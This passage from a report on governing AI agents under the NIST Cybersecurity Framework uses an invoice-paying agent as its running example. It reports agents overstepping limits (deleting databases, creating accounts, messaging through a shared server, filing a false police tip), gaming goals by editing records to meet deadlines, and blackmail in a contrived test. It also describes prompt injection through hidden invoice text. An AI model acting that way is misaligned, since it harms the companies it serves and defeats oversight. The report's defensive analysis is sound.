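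The overlays could settle questions that the CSF leaves to the reader. For example, when an agent makes a change under a clerk's login, an overlay for agents could require the audit record under AU-3 to name both the clerk and the agent. It could also explain how separation of duties works when a person can give orders to an agent with more access than that person has.

NIST's February 2026 concept paper covers how to identify AI agents. The December draft calls for a unique and traceable identity for each AI system, but this is difficult when an assistant works through an employee's own login. An organisation needs a way to specify whom an agent is acting for, with what permissions and for what task. A standards agency has good reason to take an interest, because companies will find this much easier if the makers of accounting systems and AI assistants agree on a common method.

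NIST came closest to addressing uninstructed action in its January 2026 request for information on the security of AI agents. Agencies use such requests to collect views before they decide what to do. Among other things, NIST asked about uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. In such cases, nobody has hijacked the agent or tampered with its model, but its objective differs from what the operator wanted. The accounts payable agent would fit that description if it treated "clear every open invoice" as more important than paying the right company.

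The question matters because security guidance usually assumes an attacker, as the December draft mostly does. The draft's example of uncertain autonomous behaviour is an agent that someone manipulates into running code. NIST asked about models that nobody has manipulated, which shows that it recognised the problem months before the AI laboratories disclosed their incidents, but the consultation question does not give companies any measures to implement.

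### The joint guidance on agentic AI

Six agencies from five countries published more complete advice, "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services", which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April and CISA (2026) the following day. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led the work, with support from NSA, CISA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies wrote it particularly for critical infrastructure and defence, but they encourage any organisation that uses agents to read it.

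The guidance sorts the risks into five groups. The examples in the table come from incidents and cases described earlier, and matching them to the groups requires judgement.

| Risk group | What the agencies warn about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent with too much access makes a single compromise worse | The PocketOS agent had enough access to delete the production database and its backups |
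| Design and configuration | Insecure design or set-up creates vulnerabilities | Anthropic and its partner left an internet connection open in tests that were supposed to be offline |
| Behaviour | Misaligned goals, specification gaming, deception and unexpected capabilities lead to unwanted results | An agent in AISI's tests posed as several people to get its code approved |
| Structure | Connections between agents and other systems add complexity and give attackers more ways in | OpenAI's agents left each other messages on a shared server |
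| Accountability | It is hard to trace who or what was responsible | The log attributes the agent's change of a bank number to the clerk |

A company's existing security programme is least likely to cover the behaviour group, since too much access, poor configuration and complicated connections also cause trouble with ordinary software. The behaviour group includes specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The invoice agent does this when it changes a supplier's record to match a faulty invoice, so that the invoice passes a check meant to catch it.

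The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, keeping people in oversight roles and reassessing the risks as threats change. CISA also stresses that agents should not have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. A manufacturer could apply this by letting its agent read invoices for a few months before allowing it to prepare payments. The manufacturer could withhold permission to edit bank details until someone had tested how the agent handles an invoice that fails its check.

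CISA also recommends aligning the management of agent risks with existing cybersecurity frameworks. This is sensible, since a company that already uses the CSF doesn't need a separate programme for agents. But NIST hasn't finished the profile that would show how managing agent risks fits with the CSF, so for now each company has to work that out itself.

Privilege risks fit easily under PR.AA-05, and accountability risks under GV.RR-02 and PR.PS-04, which covers logging. Behaviour risks, such as an agent gaming a goal, have no obvious place in the framework. A company can record such a risk under ID.RA-03 and watch for signs of it under DE.CM-09, but neither covers how to test for the behaviour before giving the agent access to company accounts.

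### The October 2026 Key Practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published the Key Practices, which introduced the term "control incident" and grouped ten voluntary practices into five stages. These practices are mainly for AI laboratories. For a manufacturer with an invoice agent, the joint guidance from April is a better place to start, because it is meant for organisations that use agents in their ordinary work.

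## Do rules made for staff carry over to AI agents?

Under its existing rules for finance staff, the manufacturer checks their references, trains them, splits sensitive jobs between them and closes their accounts when they leave. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should adapt such measures to the AI models it uses for sensitive work. Several of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, so they have some stake in the testing they recommend.

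The insider risk from AI models has been called "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. This fairly describes the harm, since a leaked file is just as public whoever leaked it. But each staff measure relies on something about people, such as a work history or a fear of dismissal, and an agent may have no equivalent. In the CSF, most of these measures belong to Govern, which covers responsibility and the management of staff, or to Identify, which covers the organisation's assets and the risks to them.

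### Whether the CSF assumes human users

Pistillo and colleagues point out that most insider risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel". This is only partly true of the CSF, in which four of the 106 subcategories deal with employees as people to hire, train or watch: GV.RR-04 covers human resources practices, PR.AT-01 and PR.AT-02 cover training, and DE.CM-03 covers monitoring of personnel.

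The outcomes on access are broader. Under PR.AA-01, NIST expects an organisation to manage identities and credentials for "authorized users, services, and hardware", and PR.AA-03 covers authenticating all three. An agent with its own account is a service, so both outcomes apply to it as written. Agents also have a clearer place in the inventory than staff do. The asset management category (ID.AM) mentions people as assets, but none of its subcategories calls for a list of them, whereas ID.AM-02 calls for an inventory of software, services and systems.

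The assumption that insiders are people is stronger in the SP 800-53 catalogue, which has controls for personnel screening (PS-3), termination (PS-4) and sanctions (PS-8). A company that followed these literally would screen its employees but not its AI agents. The control on separation of duties (AC-5) also refers to the duties of individuals.

The CSF's own gap is narrower. Its PR.AA outcomes cover verifying a service's identity and setting what it may access, but not how the service will behave with that access. This was a minor question when most services ran fixed routines. GV.RR-04 and the training outcomes address it for staff, but a company has to work out its own answer for agents. The staff measures are a reasonable place to start.

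### Screening

Employers check references and criminal records because people's past conduct is a rough guide to their future conduct. An agent has no comparable record. Thousands of other companies may use the same model, but they give it different instructions and tools, and few publish what went wrong.

The nearest equivalent is evaluation before deployment. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, under conditions that match the model's intended job. For the accounts payable agent, that would mean giving it test invoices with hidden text, test invoices with the wrong bank account, and a simulated month-end deadline.

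This is better than screening a person in one respect, because a company can put an agent through 300 staged temptations in an afternoon, which no employer could do with a job applicant. An agent that mishandles 1% of awkward invoices has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without a mistake (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so a clean run of 300 is decent evidence that the true rate is below 1%. A company that receives 500 awkward invoices a year could still average up to five mistakes a year.

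That calculation holds only if the staged invoices resemble the real ones. A reference check avoids this problem because it describes how somebody behaved in real work. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model's misbehaviour in adversarial tests doesn't show that it will misbehave in use. Good behaviour in tests doesn't show that it will behave well in use, either. Developers can train a model on well-known test scenarios, so the company should write its own and keep them private.

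The closest CSF outcome is ID.RA-09, which calls for assessing the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software before acquisition and use. This assessment would catch detectable tampering with a model, but not a genuine model that edits supplier records to meet deadlines.

### Training

Training works on people because they remember it and can apply a rule to cases the trainer never mentioned. A clerk who has learned to confirm new bank details by phone will probably also be suspicious of a new phone number.

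A company can give an agent standing instructions, or the model's developer can train the model further. Unlike a staff training course, instructions reach every copy of the agent at once, and the software can repeat them at the start of each task, so no annual refresher is needed. But the model processes them together with everything else it reads, including material that conflicts with them, such as an invoice. After the PocketOS agent deleted the database, it could list the rules it had broken, which suggests that having the rules available was not enough. Lists of rules also leave gaps, as Anthropic found when its model filled in a police tip form, an action that no rule prohibited.

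An agent also doesn't learn from being reprimanded. If the finance manager corrects it on Tuesday, the correction has no effect on Wednesday unless she or the software adds it to the instructions or to notes that the agent will read.

Much of the training therefore has to go to the people who work around the agent. The draft Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues applies GV.RR-04 in this way. PR.AT-02, on training people in specialised roles, fits the colleague who releases the payments. She needs to know that the agent's mistakes can be harder to spot than a person's. A person who enters a wrong bank number often leaves other signs of haste, such as a missing reference, but an agent can get the bank number wrong and fill in every other field correctly.

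### Deterrence and sanctions

A penalty deters people who think they might get caught and who care about the consequences. It works before the act, so most of the people it influences never need punishing.

A company does not have the same leverage over an agent. Pistillo and colleagues propose that organisations define the behaviours that disqualify a model from access, then revoke its authority and hold a formal review when one occurs. This is sensible and prevents repeat incidents, but it does little to prevent the first one.

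Warning an agent that misconduct will lead to its removal could backfire. In Anthropic's blackmail test, learning that it would be replaced was part of what led the agent to blackmail. The test was contrived, so it doesn't show that warnings make agents dangerous in an office, but it also gives no reason to rely on warnings.

Sanctions also work differently when the offender can be copied. Dismissing a dishonest clerk ends the risk from that clerk, but if the manufacturer shuts down the accounts payable agent and starts another with the same model and instructions, the replacement poses the same risk. If the cause lies in the model, the company also has to check every other agent that uses it.

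The remaining option is to make a person accountable, which GV.RR-02 covers. An owner can be deterred because she could lose a bonus or a job, and she can restrict the agent. Holding her accountable is fair only if she has real control over it. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026), a set of slides from the head of Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team, recommends that every non-human identity have a human owner who understands both the technology and the business. Few finance managers could explain what an access token permits, and few system administrators know which suppliers change banks often, so a mid-sized company may need to name two people and write down which of them has the authority to switch the agent off.

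### A channel for raising concerns

Insider programmes also try to give people somewhere to take a problem before they do harm. An employee who is under pressure, or who has discovered something alarming, can go to a manager, a hotline or a counsellor. These channels work if she believes that someone will listen and that she won't suffer for using them.

Francesca Gomez's *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025) provides the best evidence that something similar can work on AI models. It draws on two ideas from research on human offenders. The critical pathway model attributes insider attacks to personal tendencies, stress and a poor response from the organisation. Situational crime prevention means changing the circumstances of an offence without trying to reform the offender. Both suggest that an employer can reduce harm by offering an employee under stress a better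 option.

Gomez tested this on the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's study, using 10 models and 66,600 samples. Without countermeasures, the models used blackmail in 38.73% of samples on average. She then gave them an escalation channel run by a party outside the chain of command, with a guarantee that using it would pause events and bring an independent review. The blackmail rate fell to 1.21%. With compliance bulletins added to the emails the models read, it fell to 0.85%.

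A 32-fold reduction from an inexpensive measure, without retraining any model, is impressive. But the result covers only one kind of harm in one contrived scenario that had been public for months. The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. Gomez found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 sometimes used the compromising information even when they had no conflicting goal and faced no imminent loss of autonomy, so stress can't be the whole explanation.

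The scenario also presents the model with an obvious dilemma, but ordinary failures often don't. The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume that, by its own account, it assumed belonged only to the test environment. An agent that treats an action as routine has no reason to escalate it. An accounts payable agent that treats a supplier's record as out of date will therefore probably correct it, however good the escalation channel is.

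The manufacturer can deal with part of this by making escalation automatic. The accounting system could queue any invoice that fails its check for a person, whatever the agent produces. For less predictable problems, the agent needs a tool for setting work aside and instructions that make doing so an acceptable result. "Clear every invoice that passes the check, and list the rest with reasons" is a better instruction than "Clear every open invoice", because under the latter any invoice the agent sets aside counts as a failure.

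In Gomez's test, the guarantee of a pause and a review was only text that the model read. A company that makes the same promise has to keep it, which includes having someone answer the agent's queries. If the agent sends 60 a day, that person may start approving them unread. The topics that NIST listed for the profile in May 2026 include approval workflows, escalation paths and rules on when an agent needs a human in the loop or on the loop. A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop supervises and can step in. NIST suggests that organisations settle these matters especially for actions that are irreversible or have a large impact, which would include most payments.

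### Separation of duties and shared mistakes

Splitting a job between two people works because they would have to collude to steal, and because one can catch the other's mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad payments and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad payments will get past both (0.1 × 0.1).

Making the second reviewer another AI agent saves time, but if both agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, they may miss exactly the same payments. If so, the second review catches nothing the first missed, and the company still pays 10% of the bad invoices. Because two accounts approved each payment, the company has still achieved separation of duties under PR.AA-05 on paper.

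Real pairs of models fall between these extremes. Error correlation measures where a pair falls, from 0 when the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to 1 when they make mistakes on exactly the same cases. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of bad payments and their error correlation is *r*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this correlation for models that judge other models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which answer was better in the same 400 pairs. They were right about 92% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been unrelated. Smaller open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of leading models.

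The table applies those correlations to payments. The first reviewer misses 10% of bad payments in every row.

| Second reviewer | Misses on its own | Error correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated | 10% | 0 | 1% |
| A small open model | 34% | 0.07 | 4.4% |
| A leading model from another developer | 10% | 0.56 | 6% |
| A copy that errs on the same cases | 10% | 1 | 10% |

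A second leading model would still stop about four in ten of the bad payments that the first one missed, while an independent reviewer would stop nine in ten. By this measure, the small model is a slightly better second reviewer, despite being much worse at the job. But it would probably hold up many legitimate payments, which someone would then have to release by hand.

These figures are only illustrative, because picking the better of two answers is a different task from checking an invoice. If some of the study's reference answers were wrong, even accurate models would appear to make mistakes together, so 0.56 may be somewhat high. But that figure comes from ordinary pairs of answers, with no attacker trying to deceive the models. Hidden text that deceives one model was quite possibly written to deceive others too, so the correlation on invoices containing such text could be higher.

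Other studies also find that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers. Buying the second agent from another vendor therefore helps less than one would expect. Buying a different type of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of AI judge, though it tested only two judges of that kind.

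Kim and colleagues report that when one model marks another's work, it accepts wrong answers that match its own, so it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself. A company that uses an AI reviewer to check its accounts payable agent may therefore underestimate the agent's error rate.

People don't make fully independent mistakes either. The colleague who releases payments may assume that the agent has already checked the bank account numbers, and if her screen shows only names and amounts, she can't catch a wrong account number. Two reviewers who look at the same faulty record will make the same mistake, whether they are people or AI agents.

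A better second check uses different information. Someone could phone the valve maker on a number from the original contract, or a simple program could hold any payment if the payee's bank account changed in the past 30 days. Neither check depends on how a language model reads an invoice, and the program costs almost nothing to run.

The company also has to separate the duties of the people who instruct the agents. If the clerk can instruct both the agent that prepares payments and the agent that reviews them, she can get a payment through alone. The agents should also have no way to pass messages outside the payment process, since OpenAI's agents used a shared server to pass messages without anyone telling them to.

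### Offboarding

The procedure for departing employees works because somebody records when they leave. The human resources department knows the date, so the employee returns her laptop and the IT department closes her accounts.

Agents rarely have a set end date, so when a pilot project ends or a team moves to a newer product, the old agent sits idle with working credentials. Offboarding an agent means retiring those credentials. This can be more thorough than offboarding a person, who keeps what she knows, but the company has to find the credentials first. Saul lists service accounts, keys, access tokens, trust between agents, and the secrets that pipelines and coordinating software use, and reports that these never appear in the inventories that incident responders rely on. He recommends a tested revocation plan for each identity, so that the company learns before an emergency whether something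 else, such as the payroll export, depends on the agent's key.

Agents can also leave behind accounts they created, as they did at OpenAI and in AISI's tests. These accounts would not be on a list of credentials the company issued. Before it closes an agent's file, the company should search its systems for accounts, keys and scheduled jobs that the agent created.

The checklist for departing employees should include the agents they own and any that use their access. Otherwise, when an agent's owner resigns, the agent keeps running with nobody responsible for it. If it runs under her login, closing her account stops it, so the finance team may ask IT to leave the account open for a few weeks. ID.AM-08, on managing systems and services throughout their life cycles, applies to the agent itself. If the company rents the agent as a service, GV.SC-10 covers what happens after the contract ends,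 and Megas and colleagues advise reading the supplier's terms on data ownership and permitted uses before signing.

### What an inventory of agents must hold

Nearly all of these measures depend on knowing which agents exist. A conventional software inventory might list an agent as "invoice assistant, version 3.2, finance department". That is enough to decide when to install an update, but it doesn't show whether the agent could change a supplier's bank details.

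A useful entry for the accounts payable agent would look more like this:

| Field | Example entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Finance manager; a named system administrator as technical owner | Someone answers for the agent and can stop it |
| Task and limits | Prepares payments; must set aside invoices that fail the check | Shows whether an action was outside the agent's scope |
| Model version | The developer's exact version name, in use since 3 August | Shows which model the company tested |
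| Instructions | Standing instructions, revision 14; only the two owners may edit them | Allows the company to trace a change in behaviour |
| Tools | Read mailbox, prepare payment, edit supplier record | Shows what damage is possible |
| Data | Invoices, purchase orders, suppliers' bank details | Shows what could leak |
| Credentials | One mailbox account and one accounting account, both expiring in 90 days | Allows quick and complete revocation |
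| Normal activity | About 50 payments a day and two bank changes a month | Gives monitoring staff something to compare with |
| Last evaluation | 300 staged invoices on 1 August, no failures | Shows how old the evidence is |

Filling in the row for tools would probably have prevented the $40,000 loss, because somebody who writes "edit supplier record" next to "prepare payment" has a fair chance of noticing that the two shouldn't be combined.

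The CSF's inventory outcomes can cover all this, but they don't call for it. In the December draft, Megas and colleagues recommend that inventories include models, keys, agents, integrations and permissions, but only for AI that the security team uses in defence. For other AI systems, they say under ID.AM-02 that standard practices apply. The topics NIST proposed in May would fix much of this. They include a unique identity for every agent, with no shared credentials, and a list of each agent's tools, connectors and outside services.

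Finding the agents is harder than describing them. Megas and colleagues warn that companies can't always tell which of their systems contain AI, especially systems they buy from others. The manufacturer's accounting software might gain an assistant in a routine update. The assistant would have access to everything the software already holds, and there would be no purchase order to alert anyone. Under ID.AM-03, the draft suggests separating network traffic into four groups (people, conventional programs, AI systems and outside sources), which might reveal an agent that nobody registered. Asking suppliers about AI features at every contract renewal is simpler and would probably find more agents.

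### Why the entries go out of date

An agent can become quite a different system after a change that takes a minute, whereas a clerk is still the same person a month after passing her reference check. The developer might release a new version of the model, an administrator might add a tool, or the finance manager might add a sentence to the standing instructions because month-end is approaching.

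Each kind of change makes different entries wrong. A new model leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, but the 300 clean test invoices are now evidence about a system the company no longer uses. The likelihoods recorded under ID.RA-04 and the priorities set under ID.RA-05 rest on that evidence, so they are out of date too. If an administrator gives the agent a tool for sending email, the map of data flows (ID.AM-03) is wrong because suppliers' bank details can now leave the company. A new deadline in the instructions changes no permission or data flow, but it may raise the chance that the agent edits a record to get an invoice through, and a network scan would not detect the new deadline.

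AISI's incident in July shows how this happens to careful people. AISI had decided to allow open internet access based on a judgement about earlier models. The network was much the same as before, but the old risk assessment no longer applied to the newer models running on it.

The CSF addresses this in ID.RA-07, which covers managing changes and exceptions, assessing their risk, and recording and tracking them. Companies usually apply such a process to software releases and firewall rules, but few would think to include instructions written in English on a settings page. Under GV.PO-02, Megas and colleagues recommend updating AI policies more often than other policies. This helps, but even with quarterly reviews, a changed model can go unexamined for three months.

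It makes more sense to review the agent whenever it changes. The manufacturer could ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed until the company agrees to a new one, and rerun the staged invoices whenever the model, the tools or the standing instructions change. Rerunning 300 invoices takes little work once somebody has written them. If every request from the finance manager triggered a review, she would stop using the agent, so the company has to decide which kinds of request count as a change. "Pay the valve maker first today" needn't count, but a monthly order to clear every invoice probably should, since it changes the agent's goal for every run.

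## Can access controls keep an AI agent to its task?

Access controls can keep an agent away from anything its task doesn't require, but they are much weaker at making sure it properly uses what the task does require. The accounts payable agent has no need for the payroll files, so the company can block its access to them. But the agent needs permission to prepare payments, and that permission also lets it prepare wrong ones.

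Access controls belong to Protect, the CSF function for safeguards. Its outcomes on identity, data, platforms and networks apply to an AI agent with little change.

### Setting up the agent's access

The manufacturer should start by giving the agent its own identity (PR.AA-01). An agent that works under the clerk's login has all her permissions, and the company can't remove one from the agent without removing it from her too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. It also recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and having systems refuse any agent that isn't in it. An assistant that arrived unannounced in a software update then couldn't reach other systems until somebody registered it.

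PR.AA-01 also covers credentials. A thief can use a stolen one-year key for up to a year, so the agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done. The agent's accounts might last 90 days, but each morning a separate service could issue it a token that works for 20 minutes, long enough to process the day's invoices. The strictest version, which NIST calls zero standing privileges, leaves the agent with no permissions between jobs. NIST also advises keeping keys and passwords out of prompts. A model can repeat whatever it reads, so the surrounding software should attach the token to a request after the model has chosen an action.

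Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft. They do little about mistakes, since the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds to delete a database.

Least privilege (PR.AA-05) takes more thought. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that developers have to define it at several levels, which for the invoice agent might look like this:

- **Tools:** the agent has no tool for editing supplier records.
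- **Steps:** it can prepare a payment only for an invoice that has passed the check.
- **Details:** the payment can go only to the account on the supplier's record, and can't exceed the purchase order.
- **Data:** the accounting system returns the records of suppliers with open invoices and withholds the others.
- **Delegation:** if the agent starts a second agent to read attachments, the second one can't prepare payments.

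If the accounting software offers only broad roles, such as "accounts payable user", the company needs a small program between the agent and the accounting system to enforce finer limits.

Letting an agent choose its own limits would be a mistake. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six agents picked a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. Agents that write permissions for others do no better, according to research cited in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026). Coding agents often left out permissions that a task needed and included unnecessary ones.

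Network limits come under PR.IR-01, which covers protecting networks and environments from unauthorised access and use. The invoice agent needs to reach the mail server, the accounting system and its model. If a firewall blocks everything else, the agent can't upload the supplier list to a website, even if it tries to follow hidden text instructing it to. It could still send the list by email, so its access to the mailbox should be read-only.

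The data outcomes cover suppliers' bank details in storage (PR.DS-01), in transit (PR.DS-02) and in use (PR.DS-10). Data in use is easy to overlook. If an outside provider hosts the model, the text of every invoice leaves the company, which is one reason NIST recommends sending models as little data as possible. The company can control changes to the agent's tools and standing instructions under configuration management (PR.PS-01). PR.PS-05 covers blocking unauthorised software, including anything the agent might try to install. The agencies add that an agent should not be able to change its own privileges.

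### Permission and purpose

Suppose the manufacturer does all this but still lets the agent edit supplier records, because suppliers sometimes change banks. The valve maker's invoice arrives with an out-of-date account number, and the agent edits the record to match the invoice.

| Step | Permission required | Result | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Read the shared mailbox | Allowed | Nothing |
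| Compare it with the supplier's record | Read supplier records | Allowed | Nothing; the numbers differ, as the check should show |
| Copy the invoice's bank number into the record | Edit supplier records | Allowed | Nobody has confirmed the number with the valve maker |
| Repeat the comparison | Read supplier records | Allowed | The invoice now matches a number copied from itself |
| Prepare a $40,000 payment | Prepare payments | Allowed | The payment names the wrong account |
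| Release the payment | Release payments (a colleague) | Allowed | Her screen shows only the supplier's name and the amount |

The rule that payments may go only to the account on record doesn't help, because the agent has changed the record. The accounting system would receive the same requests if the valve maker had moved to that bank. Each request identifies an account, an action and a new value, but not the reason for the change, so no permission based on those facts can allow the right edit and refuse the wrong one.

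The CSF's wording reflects this limit. NIST ties the PR.AA category to the risk of unauthorised access, and the wrong payment involves none.

A NIST least-privilege requirement for companies that handle sensitive government information, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.05*, restricts users and "processes acting on behalf of users" to the access necessary for assigned tasks. But somebody has to translate the task into permissions before the work starts, and after that the systems check only the permissions. *Authorization Architectures* calls this an "intent-permission gap".

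A dishonest bookkeeper can exploit the same gap. Companies partly make up for it with training and the threat of dismissal, but these work poorly on agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) therefore treats judging whether an action fits the user's intent as the central problem in agent security. In its example, an agent proposes to delete all the temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, which a list of forbidden commands can't capture.

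### The confused deputy

A program can end up using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which gave this problem its name, tells a lightly altered true story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

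According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He proposes using capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise whoever holds them to write to it. The customer could not then have directed the output to the billing file, because they would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

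An invoice with hidden text works much like that file name. The criminal can't edit the valve maker's record but can supply a bank number to an agent that can. An employee can also exploit an agent's access. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs.

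*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends thinking of prompt injection as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record reports that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models. Hardy's compiler could be rewritten to keep its two authorities apart, but a language model can't reliably keep instructions apart from invoices.

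The software around the model can still keep them apart to some extent. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes short-lived permissions for each task, which a language model drafts and a conventional program checks before any action takes effect. Different sources control different parts of a permission, so text from a document can't set a destination or widen access. At the manufacturer, a bank number could then come from the supplier's record or from someone in finance, but never from an invoice. That rule would stop the criminal even if the hidden text deceived the model.

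The idea of a confused deputy fits less well when the agent does something nobody asked for. When the agent wrongly edits the record to meet a month-end deadline, no unauthorised party is using its authority. The goal came from the finance manager, who presumably may edit supplier records herself. Limiting the agent to what the person instructing it may do would therefore stop the clerk but not this edit.

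The rule about where bank numbers may come from would also stop this edit, because it restricts the action whatever the cause. But a company can write such a rule only for a danger it has foreseen.

### What zero trust adds

Under zero trust, which NIST sets out in SP 800-207, systems keep checking users after they log in. One component, the policy decision point, decides whether to allow each request, and another enforces the decision. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide, gives examples of what the decision can depend on: the requester's identity and role, the health of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location and whether the behaviour is consistent. The assigned task isn't among these examples, or among those for PR.AA-05 reproduced in Cloudaware's *PR.AA-05*, which are location, time of day and the health of the requester's device.

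Kovalsky notes that such checks rely on human signals. For an agent, the device check could detect an infected server but not a misleading invoice.

Repeated permission checks still have clear benefits. If the manufacturer withdraws a permission, the agent loses it at the next request, and a token stolen from the agent may fail when someone uses it on an unfamiliar machine. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at startup, so it can still call sensitive account functions after an attacker compromises a scheduling tool connected to it.

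Repeating the access checks would not have stopped the $40,000 payment, because the agent is registered, its server is healthy and its role allows the edit. A test for unusual behaviour might flag a tenth bank change in a month, but probably not the first.

Zero trust is more useful if the company gives the decision point information about the task. The manufacturer could allow an edit only when someone in finance has opened a bank-change request for that supplier and entered the new number. The agent's edit would fail because no such request exists for the valve maker. This works because a person has already decided what the change is for, and the software only has to enforce that decision.

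Companies can buy most of the access-control technology they need. For its final practice guide, NIST worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercially available technology. But each company has to work out for itself how to link a permission to a request to change bank details, because that depends on how its finance department operates.

### Approval and transaction limits

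Where permissions can't separate a right action from a wrong one, a company can have a person review the action first. The agencies recommend human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. They also say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are, rather than the agent, which may treat a risky edit as routine.

People often miss dangerous commands when they are asked to approve an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its users before running commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test with dangerous commands, people caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to a blog post by Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session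 and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic ran the test and has an interest in the result, because the classifier replaces the person in the new default mode. A line of code is also harder to read at a glance than a payment. Still, a person who catches one dangerous command in seven is a weak safeguard. Adding a classifier or a second agent can help, though either may miss the same things the first agent misses.

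Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual requests. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Either way, it seems better to ask users for a few important decisions than for many minor ones.

The invoice agent prepares about 50 payments a day and makes two bank changes a month. Approving each payment separately would require about 1,000 decisions a month. A reviewer who approved the bank changes instead would make two, and could phone the supplier each time. The reviewer should also see the old and new numbers side by side.

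Approval also slows work down. Anthropic says business users of the automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes than others, although keen users may be more likely to choose it. In accounts payable, a payment might wait a day because a supplier hasn't returned a call, but that delay is acceptable when there are only two bank changes a month.

NIST also proposes transaction limits. With a $10,000 limit on the payments the agent could prepare, the accounting system would have held the $40,000 for a person to examine. But an attacker could use hidden text to instruct the agent to split the sum into five payments of $8,000, so the limit should apply to a supplier's weekly total as well as to each payment. Limits also delay every large legitimate invoice. A manufacturer that regularly buys expensive parts might do better to set a low limit only for payments to bank accounts that have recently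 changed.

### Would least privilege have prevented the known cases?

One can read the incidents of 2026 as ordinary failures of access control, in which companies and laboratories gave agents too much access. The remedy would then be to limit that access, as security staff have recommended for decades. In TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga similarly recommends starting with a narrow, short-lived credential for every agent and control over which outside systems it can reach.

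The six best-documented incidents partly support this view. The table gives a judgement of which limit might have prevented each incident and what the agent would have lost with that limit in place.

| Case | Limit that might have prevented it | Cost to the agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No permission to delete storage that the live system uses | Very little |
| Anthropic's three breached organisations | A closed internet connection, which Anthropic thought it had | None |
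| Hugging Face | Stronger isolation, since the agents got past the existing barriers | Very little |
| AISI | Read-only access to a list of approved download sites | Some tools might be out of reach |
| False police tip | A browser that can't submit forms | Large, because the agent was supposed to try out web pages |
| Services Australia | None that would clearly have worked | A ban on the Medicare site would have removed a natural source |

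Account permissions alone would have prevented the PocketOS incident. Adding effective network limits would also have prevented Anthropic's breaches and the Hugging Face incident. Together, these ordinary controls would have addressed half of the cases at almost no cost, which is a strong argument for putting them in place first. But at Hugging Face a barrier failed, so a stricter policy wouldn't have helped unless OpenAI had also enforced it better.

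The Medicare case is the hardest to reconcile with this view. The agent's task, researching public spending on medicines, required a connection to the Medicare statistics site, so even a careful list of approved websites would probably have included it. Read-only access would not have stopped the agent from misusing that connection to open files that weren't public.

Least privilege therefore protects much better against an agent that strays outside its task than against one that does its task badly. If an attacker hijacks the agent, least privilege limits what the attacker can reach. It also helps against a dishonest clerk using the agent, provided the agent can't do anything for her that she couldn't do herself. An action nobody asked for is hardest to prevent when it uses a permission the agent needs for its task. Companies may also notice such actions less often, because no system denies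 the request.

### What narrow access costs

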